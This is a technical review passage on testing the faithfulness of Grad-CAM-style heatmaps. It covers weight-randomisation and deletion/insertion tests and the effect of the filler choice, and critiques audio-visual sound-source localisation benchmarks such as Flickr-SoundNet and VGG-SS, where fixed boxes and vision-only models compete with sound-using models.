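A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the squared heat is in the strip, not that 22.7% of the total heat is. A map with equal heat everywhere would score about 49, so EigenCAM did slightly worse than a map with no information about location. Grad-CAM's scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. The measure is also lenient, because it counts only heat in the bottom 24% of the picture as an error, although the fully connected layer ignores nine rows of cells.

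Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure real changes in the score, yet they did little better than Grad-CAM. This suggests that the main problem is giving each feature map a single weight, not using gradients to compute that weight.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a similar test from grids of four photographs, in which each class score could depend on only one photograph. They put the same class at the top left and the bottom right. Some methods highlighted the bottom-right photograph when explaining the top-left score, even though that photograph could not have affected it.

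Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The linear layer does not use the lower half of the feature maps, and all the other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM heat is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the unused half.

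The theorem covers an average over random starting weights, so it does not show what a trained network will do. The positive average heat is also not very surprising, because the ReLU removes negative values from the weighted sum of the feature maps. Without the ReLU, the heat would average zero, since random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The experiment with the trained network is therefore the stronger evidence.

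HiResCAM gets its perfect result by setting all nine ignored rows of cells to zero. This leaves 61% of the enlarged map blank, although only 24% of the image is unused. The rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, can still affect the score through the receptive fields of the cells above. A blank region in a HiResCAM map therefore does not prove that the network ignored that part of the photograph.

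### Choosing a method for a given architecture

The best choice depends mainly on how the network gets from the chosen layer to the score.

| Between the chosen layer and the score | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Average pooling, then any other layers | Grad-CAM (HiResCAM gives the same map) |
| One linear layer with a weight for each position | HiResCAM, which is exact at the last convolutional layer |
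| Several fully connected layers, as in VGG | HiResCAM, with a removal test |
| More convolutional layers, attention or best-match pooling | HiResCAM or LayerCAM, with a removal test |

LayerCAM also works cell by cell but uses only the positive gradients. *On Thin Ice* (2025) used both methods to explain a detector of animals in aerial photographs, where the animals are often small, so a broad highlighted region would be of little use.

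To see whether Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients could matter, one can check whether the gradients vary across each feature map. If they do, it is worth drawing a HiResCAM map as well, which takes almost no extra computation because it uses the same gradients. A region that is hot in the Grad-CAM map but cold in the HiResCAM map may be highlighted only because of the averaging. Both maps need to come from the same layer, since Rao and colleagues found that apparent differences between some methods essentially vanish when the layer is the same.

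Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are slower because they run the network once for every feature map, or 512 times for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The extra computation helps more with some networks than others. Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the hottest 30% of pixels and measured how far VGG-16's confidence fell. The average fall was 38.9% with Ablation-CAM, 43.4% with Grad-CAM and 60.0% with Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50, with the hottest 20% of pixels, the results were nearly equal, at 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. Desai and Ramaswamy had expected this because ResNet-50 has no block of fully connected layers after its pooling step.

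A newer variant of Grad-CAM is not necessarily more faithful, even if its maps look sharper. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a small network that recognises hand signs. When the researchers used each map to mask the image, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, but the network used the whole hand. He and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ for their dog maps, so the tight heat on the dog's mouth may partly reflect the method. This would not explain why the heat spread out in the other version of their network.

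## Testing the map by scrambling the model and removing parts of the input

Two kinds of experiment can test whether a heatmap reflects the network it is meant to explain. A randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and checks that the map changes. A removal test hides parts of the input and checks whether the output changes most when the areas highlighted most strongly are hidden. Neither test depends on the formula used to compute the map, so both work for Grad-CAM and all its variants. In an audio-visual classifier, a removal test must also account for the audio, which can keep the prediction the same however much of the image is hidden.

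### Scrambling the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The most common version works down from the output:

1. Make a map for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers.
3. Make the map again for the same class, and measure how similar it is to the first, for instance by rank correlation.
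4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
5. Repeat with many images.

If the map stays the same after the model's weights are scrambled, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned, because an untrained network would produce the same map. Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges in the photograph, and Guided Grad-CAM keeps those edges. A viewer could therefore see a clear outline of a dog even when the network can no longer distinguish dogs from other objects.

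*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* applies a shorter version of the randomisation test to a network that classifies hand signs. The researchers randomised only the final stage and the classifier on top of it. The Grad-CAM maps, which had marked the hand, became almost uniform.

The scrambling test detects maps that do not depend on the model. A faithful map must pass it, but a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it. Grad-CAM can pass and still highlight a region that had no effect on the score, as it did with one of the two similar dogs and with the unused strip at the bottom of the image.

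In an audio-visual classifier, one can also randomise only the audio branch and keep the class fixed. If the classifier adds an image term to a sound term, the image map will not change. If the map changes in another design, the audio weights influence it, but they may not be guiding it to the source of the sound.

### Occlusion, deletion and insertion

The oldest removal test is occlusion. A program covers one patch of the image with a grey square, records how far the class score falls, then moves the square and repeats. The resulting map shows the measured effect of covering each patch on the class score.

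Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the standard for faithfulness. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with these maps averaged 0.254, where 1 would mean that both maps ranked the regions identically and 0 would mean no relation. This was higher than the 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, but it is still weak agreement. Squaring 0.254 gives about 0.06, so the ranking of regions by heat accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in their ranking by measured effect.

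Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, 0.261, although it fails the randomisation test. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard. Photographs rarely contain grey squares, and covering one of a dog's ears may not change the model's output while the other is visible. Its main practical drawback is that it is slow. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 explanation methods and found that occlusion took about 11 seconds per image, compared with 26.5 milliseconds for Grad-CAM.

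Deletion and insertion test an existing map with far fewer runs of the network. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced both measures in 2018. For deletion:

1. Rank the pixels from hottest to coldest.
2. Record the network's probability for the class.
3. Replace the hottest few per cent of the pixels with a filler, such as black or a blurred copy of the image.
4. Record the probability again, and continue until nothing of the original remains.
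5. Plot the probability against the share removed, and compute the area under the curve.

Insertion starts with only the filler and restores the hottest pixels first. With a good map, the probability falls early during deletion, giving a small area under the probability curve, and recovers early during insertion, giving a large one.

Suppose a picture has four equal regions, which the map ranks in the order muzzle, body, lawn and fence. The table gives the classifier's probability for "dog" as a program removes or restores the regions one at a time. The random rows are averages over all possible orders.

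| | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, hottest first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Insertion, hottest first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Each area is the sum of the averages of neighbouring pairs of probabilities, multiplied by the step of 0.25. For the first row, that is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30.

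The 0.30 is hard to interpret without the 0.50 for the random order, because a network that loses confidence after slight damage to its input will give a small area for any map, and a robust one will give a large area. The random order shows what an uninformative map would score on the same network with the same filler.

### Conflicting results from 2026

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran these tests on networks that inspect silicon wafers. Each input is a 64 by 64 pixel map of which chips on the wafer failed, and the network classifies the pattern of defects. They filled removed pixels with zero, the background value. The hand-sign researchers used 224 by 224 pixel photographs and a blurred filler. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better.

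| Task and network | Method | Map | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, ResNet-18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Wafers, DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Wafers, small vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.480 |
| Wafers, small vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |
| Hand signs, small convolutional network | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.211 |

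On the wafers, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order did about as much damage as removing them at random. On the hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beat the random order, with an insertion area of 0.888 compared with 0.605.

In the wafer study, Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, a method that Petsiuk and colleagues published with the deletion test. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives more heat to the parts that are visible when the model's confidence is high. For the same ResNet, it had a deletion area of 0.091. The comparison with Grad-CAM favours RISE, which builds its map by filling pixels with zero, just as the test does. But it still shows that the prediction depended on a small set of pixels that Grad-CAM missed.

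Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to how closely each method follows the path that information takes through the network. This explanation favours methods that read attention weights over methods that work back from gradients.

The size of the grid offers a simpler explanation for the convolutional networks. A standard ResNet-18 reduces a 64-by-64-pixel image to a 2-by-2 grid, and each cell can respond to the whole wafer, so the map gives little information about which chips mattered. The published maps are consistent with this, since the ResNet's heat was a blob in the upper left corner for all nine pattern types. The hand-sign network had a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, and each of its photographs showed a large hand.

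Grad-CAM's poor score on the transformer may have another cause. Jia and colleagues took the map from the last layer, where the patch tokens can receive no gradient, and one of their figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this network. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so they would be deleted in an arbitrary order, which would explain a score so close to random. In that case, the score would not be a fair test of Grad-CAM applied to a suitable layer.

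The ranking also reversed on photographs of manufactured objects, 256 pixels wide, where Grad-CAM on the ResNet had a deletion area of 0.413 and attention rollout on the transformer had one of 0.770. A standard ResNet-18 has 8 by 8 cells at that image size, which may have helped Grad-CAM. But these networks had also been trained on ImageNet first, the task had only two classes, and the results include no random control.

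Other work suggests that the network is a major factor. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) kept only the parts of each image that the heatmap highlighted and measured how much confidence the network lost. With Grad-CAM, the average loss was 15% for three convolutional networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, 19% for three versions of VGG and 79% for two vision transformers. A very broad map would do well on this measure because it hides almost nothing, but the transformers' maps contained nearly as much heat as the others, so breadth does not explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from transformers performing poorly on masked images, since the paper reports no random control.

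### What the filler does to the score

The choice of filler can by itself create or remove an advantage. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They kept the network and the maps the same and changed only how they removed patches.

| Way of removing a patch | Grad-CAM | Random order | Difference |
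|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any real intensity | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.008 |
| White, far above any real intensity | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own minimum intensity | 0.323 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.176 |

Attention masking removes a patch without replacing it. It blocks the transformer's other tokens from attending to the patch, so the network computes its output from the remaining patches.

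Grad-CAM's area hardly changed, while the area for the random order rose from 0.355 to 0.512. Impossibly black patches seem to disrupt the network wherever they fall, so its confidence drops sharply early on in any order, and a good map cannot do better than a random one. A researcher who tried only black would have concluded that Grad-CAM was no better than chance. The network classified only 57% of its 116 test scans correctly, but the comparison does not depend on high accuracy.

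This effect probably does not explain the wafer result. The random order scored about 0.5 in that test, and attention rollout and RISE scored far lower with the same filler, so scores could still vary widely. The filler also affected the ranking of methods. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, Grad-CAM on the ResNet became the best of their four main pairings, at 0.559, and attention rollout fell to 0.693. Blurring a compact cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which would penalise a map for locating the cluster precisely.

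The three studies suggest that the coarse grid and the type of network explain much of the disagreement between the wafer and hand-sign results, though no experiment has varied one factor at a time across both tasks. Raw areas from different studies are also not comparable. Grad-CAM's 0.336 on the scans is good compared with a random 0.512, but the same area would be worse than random on the hand signs.

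Removing single pixels in random order is also a weak baseline. The removed pixels are scattered across the image, whereas following a heatmap removes whole regions at once, and even a plain blob in the middle of the picture might outperform the random order. A stricter control would use the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph, or the same map shifted sideways. If the real map does no better than those, its success may come from its shape or from the photographer's habit of centring the subject.

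Some measures hardly distinguish between methods. Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness correlation, which removes small random sets of pixels and checks whether removing sets with more heat changes the output more. Across eight networks, every method's average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each set contained 224 of about 50,000 pixels, which may be too few to affect the output. A related measure, which removes pixels in order of heat, was 0.229 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer, so a good score on one network is weak evidence that a method will score well on another.

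It is just as hard to choose the method in advance. HiResCAM avoids Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, yet it did worse than Grad-CAM on the MRI transformer under attention masking, with a deletion area of 0.417. Supporting claim 2, that the prediction depends on the hot region, therefore requires a removal test on the network in question, preferably with at least two fillers and the random-order result reported for each.

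### How much the prediction depends on the image at all

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about photographs. When the question was what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part. But many fire hydrants are red, so a network could answer "red" from the question alone. Similarly, a classifier given a bark and a photograph of a dog could answer "dog" from the sound alone.

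The simplest check is to run the classifier on a test set three times, with both inputs, with the image blanked, and with the sound blanked. If accuracy is 80% with both and 78% with no image, few of the correct answers needed the picture. However, a blank image is an unusual input and may itself affect the network's output. Shuffling avoids this by pairing each recording with a real photograph from another clip. But a photograph of a piano is evidence against "dog barking", whereas a blank image only removes evidence for it. Using both methods shows whether the result depends on how the image was replaced.

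Three published measures, designed mainly for images with text, refine this check. They also work with sound because they require only a way to swap or hide an input.

In 2021, Itai Gat, Idan Schwartz and Alexander Schwing proposed the perceptual score, which uses shuffling. One version is the accuracy lost by shuffling an input, divided by the original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 74% with shuffled images and to 20% with shuffled sounds, the scores are 0.075 for the image and 0.75 for the sound.

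EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), which Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee introduced in 2020, measures whether the combination of inputs matters. It runs the network on every pairing of the test images and sounds, then replaces each score y(v, s) with the closest sum of an image term and a sound term:

ŷ(v, s) = (average over all sounds with image v) + (average over all images with sound s) − (average over all pairs)

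Suppose a matching network gives 1 to a dog with a bark and to a piano with piano music, and 0 to the two mismatched pairs. Every average is 0.5, so every new score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the scores no longer separate matched pairs from mismatched ones. A classifier that already adds an image term to a sound term keeps exactly the same scores. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, the network did not need to relate the sound to the picture to get its answers right. Hessel and Lee found that accuracy often changed little in seven tasks that combine images and text.

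MM-SHAP, which Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank proposed in 2022, measures how much each input contributes to a model's output, without using accuracy. It divides the image and the other input into pieces and estimates each piece's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the output across all combinations of the other pieces. It then adds up the absolute values for each input and reports each input's share of the total. In the dog-and-piano picture, the dog adds 2 to the score for "dog", the piano subtracts 0.5 and the bark adds 8.5. If hidden pieces contribute nothing, the image's share is 2.5 out of 11, or 23%.

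These measures test different things. EMAP leaves the accuracy of an additive classifier unchanged even if the image matters a great deal to it, so unchanged accuracy does not show that the network ignores the image. The perceptual score is an average over a test set. A network may need the image for quiet or ambiguous clips and hardly use it for a loud bark, so a published heatmap needs a check on the specific clip it shows.

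### Removing regions with the sound on and off

For a single clip, a researcher can hide the hot region twice, once with the recording playing and once with silence instead. In the dog-and-piano picture, suppose that silence and blank regions add nothing to the classifier's score for "dog", and that the classifier turns that score into a yes-or-no probability.

| Picture | Score with bark | Probability with bark | Score in silence | Probability in silence |
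|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 0.99995 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Dog hidden | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| All blank | 8.5 | 0.9998 | 0 | 0.50 |

The Grad-CAM map shows the dog in full red both with the bark playing and in silence. With the bark playing, hiding the dog lowers the probability by only about 0.0003, because the sound alone is enough for the model to predict the class. Claim 1 is true of this prediction, but claim 2 is false in practice. In silence, hiding the dog lowers the probability by 0.44 and reverses the prediction.

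The score falls by 2 whether the sound is on or off, so someone who recorded only scores would conclude that the dog matters equally in both cases. Recording only probabilities with the sound on might lead to the conclusion that the network cannot detect the dog. Reporting both scores and probabilities, with the sound on and off, avoids these mistakes.

The two conditions also show whether the region's importance depends on the sound. Write R for the hot region, v∖R for the picture without it and 0 for silence:

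D = [y(v, s) − y(v∖R, s)] − [y(v, 0) − y(v∖R, 0)]

For the additive classifier, D = 2 − 2 = 0. The network in the earlier example, which scores the match between the sound and the average image features, gave this picture a score of 1 with the bark. All of that score came from the dog, so hiding the dog lowers it by 1. If silence has an embedding of zeros, the score is 0 with or without the dog, so hiding the dog changes nothing and D = 1 − 0 = 1.

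A value of D well away from zero is evidence that the network combines the sound with that region. Claim 4 requires this, but it is not enough, because the heat might lie on the same region whatever the recording. Real networks also rarely treat silence as the absence of input, especially if they rescale every embedding to the same length, so it is worth repeating the calculation with quiet noise instead of silence.

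Deletion curves need the same care. With the bark playing, the probability in this example stays above 0.999 however much of the picture is removed, so the area under the curve is almost 1 whether pixels are removed in Grad-CAM order, in random order or coldest first. On the wafers, where other methods found the important pixels, a Grad-CAM score close to random meant a poor map. In a classifier of images and sound, it may mean only that the recording alone was enough to determine the answer. Repeating the test with silent audio can distinguish between these two explanations.

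## Comparing the map with the place of the sounding object

Researchers usually test claim 3, that the hot region contains the sounding object, by comparing the heatmap with boxes people have drawn around the source. This measures localisation accuracy, but a method can score well without using the sound. On one common test set, a fixed box in the middle of every picture scores nearly as well as a trained model.

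### The two main test sets

*Learning to Localize Sound Source in Visual Scenes* (Senocak, Oh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the older set, which is drawn from Flickr-SoundNet, a collection of more than two million images paired with sound. For each of 5,000 randomly chosen frames, three people listened to 20 seconds of sound, drew a box where they thought it came from, and tagged the source as an object or as ambient sound, such as wind. The researchers discarded the ambient cases, kept the 2,786 pairs for which all three people agreed that the sounding object was in the frame, and chose 250 of these at random for testing. Papers usually call this test set Flickr-SoundNet too. The selection removed the off-screen and ambiguous sounds that are common in ordinary video.

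In *Localizing Visual Sounds the Hard Way*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) considered a set of 250 pictures of about 50 kinds of object too small. Their set, VGG-SS, has 5,158 ten-second YouTube clips in 220 classes, with boxes on the middle frame of each clip. An object detector drew boxes on roughly 8,000 candidate frames, and people annotated the others by hand. The team dropped about 50 classes that are hard to locate in an image, such as hail and wind. If two objects made the sound together, they drew a tight box around the point of contact. They then watched the five seconds around each frame to check that the boxed object was making the sound. About 10% of the final frames have more than one box.

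### From heatmap to score

To score a heatmap on these sets, a researcher typically does the following:

1. Enlarge the heatmap and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Keep the pixels with a value above 0.5 as the predicted region.
3. Measure how well this region overlaps the annotators' boxes.
4. Count the picture as a success if the overlap is above 0.5.

The overlap measure is consensus intersection over union (cIoU), which Senocak, Oh and colleagues introduced to combine the boxes of several annotators. Each pixel i first gets a weight:

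gᵢ = min( nᵢ / 2, 1 )

Here nᵢ is the number of annotators whose box contains the pixel. A pixel inside two or three boxes has a weight of 1, a pixel inside one box has 0.5, and a pixel outside all of them has 0. Write A for the predicted region and G for all the pixels with a weight above 0. Then:

cIoU = Σ_{i∈A} gᵢ / ( Σᵢ gᵢ + |A∖G| )

The numerator of cIoU is the sum of the weights that the prediction covers. The denominator is the total weight plus the number of predicted pixels outside every box. VGG-SS has only one set of boxes, so for this dataset cIoU is in effect the ordinary intersection over union.

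Suppose a dog covers 40 cells of a grid and its head covers 10 of them. Two annotators box only the head, and one boxes the whole dog. The head cells each have a weight of 1 and the other 30 each have a weight of 0.5, so the total weight is 25. A heatmap that marks only the head scores 10/25 = 0.4 and fails. A heatmap that marks the whole dog scores 25/25 = 1, even though two of the three annotators thought the sound came from the head. The larger region scores higher because there is no penalty for marking cells that are inside at least one annotator's box.

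"cIoU@0.5" is the share of pictures with a cIoU above 0.5. A result of 0.618, or 61.8%, means that about 62 pictures in 100 passed this threshold, not that the average overlap was 0.618. Papers also report the area under the curve (AUC) of the share of pictures that pass, plotted against thresholds from 0 to 1. This area equals the average cIoU.

### How the threshold and the boxes affect the result

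Papers choose the predicted region in different ways. *Aligning Sight and Sound* (Senocak, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice as keeping the hottest 50% of pixels, which differs from keeping every pixel above half the maximum. If a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map has a single hot cell, the pixels above half the maximum cover about 1% of the enlarged picture. The hottest 50% would include large areas with no heat, unless the code excludes pixels with a value of zero. The choice of rule can therefore change whether a heatmap passes.

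Keeping half the picture also makes it impossible to locate small objects correctly. If an object covers 10% of the picture, the best possible overlap is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, however accurate the heatmap is. Senocak, Ryu and colleagues propose an adaptive version that keeps as many pixels as the annotated box contains. With this change, the score of their best model without extra visual guidance rises from 41.4% to 57.3% on VGG-SS. The adaptive version is fairer to small objects, but it gives the method the size of the annotated box.

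*A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio* (Juanola et al., 2024) proposes one threshold for all pictures, because adapting the threshold to each picture uses prior information. The paper reports results with both kinds of threshold, and sets the common one from the model's responses to sounds that have no source in the picture. A common threshold requires the raw heatmap values, which the usual rescaling removes.

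Scoring against boxes can also penalise a precise heatmap. A guitar held diagonally may fill only a third of its box, so a map that traced the guitar exactly would score 0.33 and fail. *Hearing and Seeing Through CLIP* (2025) found that its model's detailed maps, which resemble object outlines, could get lower cIoU scores despite clearly marking the sounding region. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) provides pixel masks instead of boxes for 3,951 samples that contain two sources. A segmentation program turned the VGG-SS boxes into candidate outlines, and people chose the best outline or corrected it.

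### Why a box in the middle can pass

A method could ignore both the image and the sound and always predict a central box covering half the image. If the sounding object lies inside the box and covers 40% of the image, the intersection is 0.4 and the union is 0.5, so the overlap is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which passes comfortably. If the object covers only 10% of the image, the overlap is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which fails.

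More generally, an object that lies inside the box and covers a fraction a of the picture gives an overlap of 2a, so it passes if it covers more than a quarter of the picture. An object that contains the whole box gives an overlap of 0.5/a, so it passes unless it fills the frame. The central box therefore succeeds on most large, centred subjects, which are what people tend to film.

Wu and colleagues measured the boxes in both test sets and found that most were near the middle of the picture. In more than half of the frames, the boxes covered over 30% of the picture. A central box could therefore serve as a baseline for judging trained models, including RCGrad, which makes its Grad-CAM map by sending the audio embedding back through the image network.

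Wu and colleagues also used two harder sets. Music Synthesis has 455 composite pictures, each showing four musical instruments, two of which are playing. Its baseline was four boxes, one in each quarter of the picture. Urbansas has street scenes with up to 25 vehicles marked with boxes. They used 10,802 of its frames, again with the central box as the baseline. They set the pass mark at 0.5 for the first two sets and 0.3 for the harder two. The table gives the share of successes.

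| Method | Flickr-SoundNet | VGG-SS | Music Synthesis | Urbansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed box or boxes | 0.618 | 0.323 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| LVS | 0.667 | 0.263 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| RCGrad | 0.679 | 0.226 | 0.369 | 0.175 |
| CLIP with sound | 0.482 | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.073 |
| CLIP with a written label | – | 0.241 | – | 0.219 |

The LVS model, which Chen, Xie and colleagues published with VGG-SS, compares the sound with each part of the picture. The two CLIP rows use a large image transformer and a heatmap method designed for transformers.

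On Flickr-SoundNet, RCGrad beat the fixed box by 6.1 percentage points, or about 15 of the 250 pictures. On VGG-SS, the fixed box beat every trained model in the table. Reporting only RCGrad's 67.9% on Flickr-SoundNet would make the model seem good at finding sound sources, even though the fixed box gets most of that score without any input.

Part of LVS's success may have the same explanation. Its predicted regions covered about half the picture on all four sets and tended to lie near the centre whatever the scene showed. Large central regions suit the first two sets but not the other two, where the objects are smaller. RCGrad's regions varied more in size and matched the annotated areas better.

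RCGrad's clear lead on the harder sets shows that its heatmap follows the content of the picture, but is weaker evidence that the heatmap follows the sound. Suppose a music picture shows four instruments of equal size, two of them playing, and the heatmap covers all four. If the two playing instruments form a single target, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, well above the pass mark of 0.3. A model could therefore pass without distinguishing the playing instruments from the silent ones. Wu and colleagues did not test an image-only model on these scenes.

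The last row of the table raises a similar doubt about the street scenes. The CLIP model got the best score in the comparison, 0.219, when it was given the vehicle's written label instead of the recording. The type of object was therefore enough information to score higher than RCGrad did with the sound.

### Parked vehicles and optical flow

The label "car" applies to both moving and parked cars, and RCGrad failed to distinguish them in the street scene where it highlighted the parked vehicle. In *FLOWGRAD*, Singh, Zinemanas and colleagues (2022) identified this as one of RCGrad's main weaknesses and added optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between consecutive frames.

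The simplest version of FlowGrad, FlowGrad-H, multiplies the RCGrad map by the amount of motion at each pixel. If a parked van has a heat of 1 and no motion, the product is 0. If a passing car has a heat of 0.6 and a motion value of 0.9, the product is 0.54, so the car becomes the hottest object. Two other versions learn to use the motion, either as an extra channel of the image or through a separate network. The team tested all three on 5,704 Urbansas frames in which the sounding vehicle was visible.

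| Method | Uses sound | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RCGrad | Yes | 0.16 |
| FlowGrad, motion as an image channel | Yes | 0.26 |
| Optical flow alone | No | 0.33 |
| FlowGrad, separate motion network | Yes | 0.37 |
| FlowGrad-H | Yes | 0.50 |
| Vehicle detector that ignores stationary vehicles | No | 0.68 |

Motion alone scored twice as high as RCGrad, and the best method was a vehicle detector with no access to the sound. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on labelled boxes and an object detector had produced the boxes in the test set. Even so, the result shows that a method can do well on these street scenes without using the sound.

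FlowGrad-H did much better than optical flow alone, so the RCGrad map helped. Singh and colleagues point out that moving leaves have high optical flow but little heat in the RCGrad map when the sound is an engine. An image network that recognises vehicles could also rule out the leaves, so this gain does not show that the recording was necessary.

Multiplying by motion also introduces errors. A bus idling at a traffic light makes a sound but does not move, so FlowGrad-H removes it. A shaky camera also causes problems because it makes everything appear to move. Singh and colleagues suggest measuring motion over five seconds instead of an eighth of a second, which would help with vehicles that have only just stopped.

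### Heatmaps from the image alone

Oya and colleagues ran a more direct test on Flickr-SoundNet by measuring how well several maps made without sound located the sounding object. The first was a Grad-CAM map from a VGG network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They made one version for the network's top class and another by taking the highest value at each pixel across the maps for its top 100 classes.

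They also trained their own model in two parts. The first takes only the picture as input and marks everything that could make a sound, and the second uses the recording to select among those objects. This let them score the same trained model before and after it used the sound.

| Map | Uses sound at test time | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | No | 34.1% |
| ImageNet Grad-CAM, top class | No | 45.7% |
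| ImageNet Grad-CAM, top 100 classes | No | 52.7% |
| Oya and colleagues' model, first part | No | 66.8% |
| Oya and colleagues' model, both parts | Yes | 68.4% |

Adding the sound raised the score by 1.6 percentage points, or four pictures out of 250. The result was similar for models trained on human annotations. A network that received only the picture scored 79.3%, while the supervised model of Senocak, Oh and colleagues, which also received the sound, scored 80.4%.

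The first part of the model did learn from sound, because the training used matching and mismatched pairs of pictures and recordings. It could learn from these pairs that dogs make sounds and cabinets do not, which is probably why it beat ordinary Grad-CAM by 14 points. The small gap therefore shows only that the model hardly needed sound at test time.

Oya and colleagues tested when the recording helps by picking 30 extra examples in which every possible source was making sound and 30 in which some were silent. Sound raised the success rate from 55.7% to 58.5% in the first group and from 31.9% to 44.5% in the second. The groups are small and hand-picked, but the results suggest that the model could use the recording and that the standard test seldom required it. They also built composite pictures in which the model had to choose between sources.

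Random prediction is a poor baseline because its score depends on what "random" means. Oya and colleagues report 34.1% and Senocak, Oh and colleagues report 0.12% on the same test set, although both report an AUC of 32.3%. A random score can be close to zero when the marked pixels are scattered. If a method marks half of all pixels at random, it covers half of an object of area a, and its overlap is a/(1 + a). This is below 0.5 unless the object fills the frame, so scattered pixels almost never pass. A central box is a much stricter test because it has the compact shape of a real prediction.

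### A vision-only model on VGG-SS

VGG-SS is larger and more varied than Flickr-SoundNet, but it has a similar problem. In *Unveiling Visual Biases in Audio-Visual Localization Benchmarks*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether they could identify the sounding object from the picture alone in 300 randomly chosen VGG-SS videos. The annotators said yes for nearly 90%. This figure is less firm than one from a test in which people had to mark the source without knowing the answer, because only one person judged each video and the question was only whether the source was identifiable.

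The team then gave the middle frames to MiniGPT-v2, a model that takes images and text but no sound, and prompted it to draw a box around the most likely source. It succeeded on 48.88% of VGG-SS. The best self-supervised audio-visual model in the comparison, FNAC, scored 39.50%. DMT, another audio-visual model, trained on about 80% of the annotated VGG-SS examples and scored 48.80% on the rest.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. MiniGPT-v2 had been trained on large collections of labelled pictures, and the researchers trained it further on object detection data so that it would give its answers as boxes. FNAC had no such training in drawing boxes, so part of the nine-point gap may come from better boxes rather than better guesses about the source. The benchmark still fails as a test of whether models use sound, because a model with no access to the sound could outscore models designed to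 use it.

Chen, Yue and colleagues found the same problem in Epic-Sounding-Object, which consists of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. At a threshold of 0.2, a detector that looks for hands touching objects had a success rate of 43.3%, compared with 38.7% for the best audio-visual model. The detector often failed when the sounding object was not in contact with a hand, such as a pot of boiling water.

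On VGG-SS, the vision-only model had trouble with similar objects, several possible sources, and actions that a single frame does not show. A video model could handle those actions without using sound. The researchers suggest removing the examples that vision-only models can solve, which would leave a smaller test that depends more on the audio.

### VGG-SS in 2026

Newer audio-visual models have passed MiniGPT-v2's score. *SOUPLE* (Nguyen and Park, March 2026) reported 53.2% on VGG-SS, and 54.8% after longer training. The model converts the sound into a form that CLIP's text network can process, then uses a segmentation network to mark the matching part of the picture. The closest earlier method, ACL-SSL, scored 49.5%.

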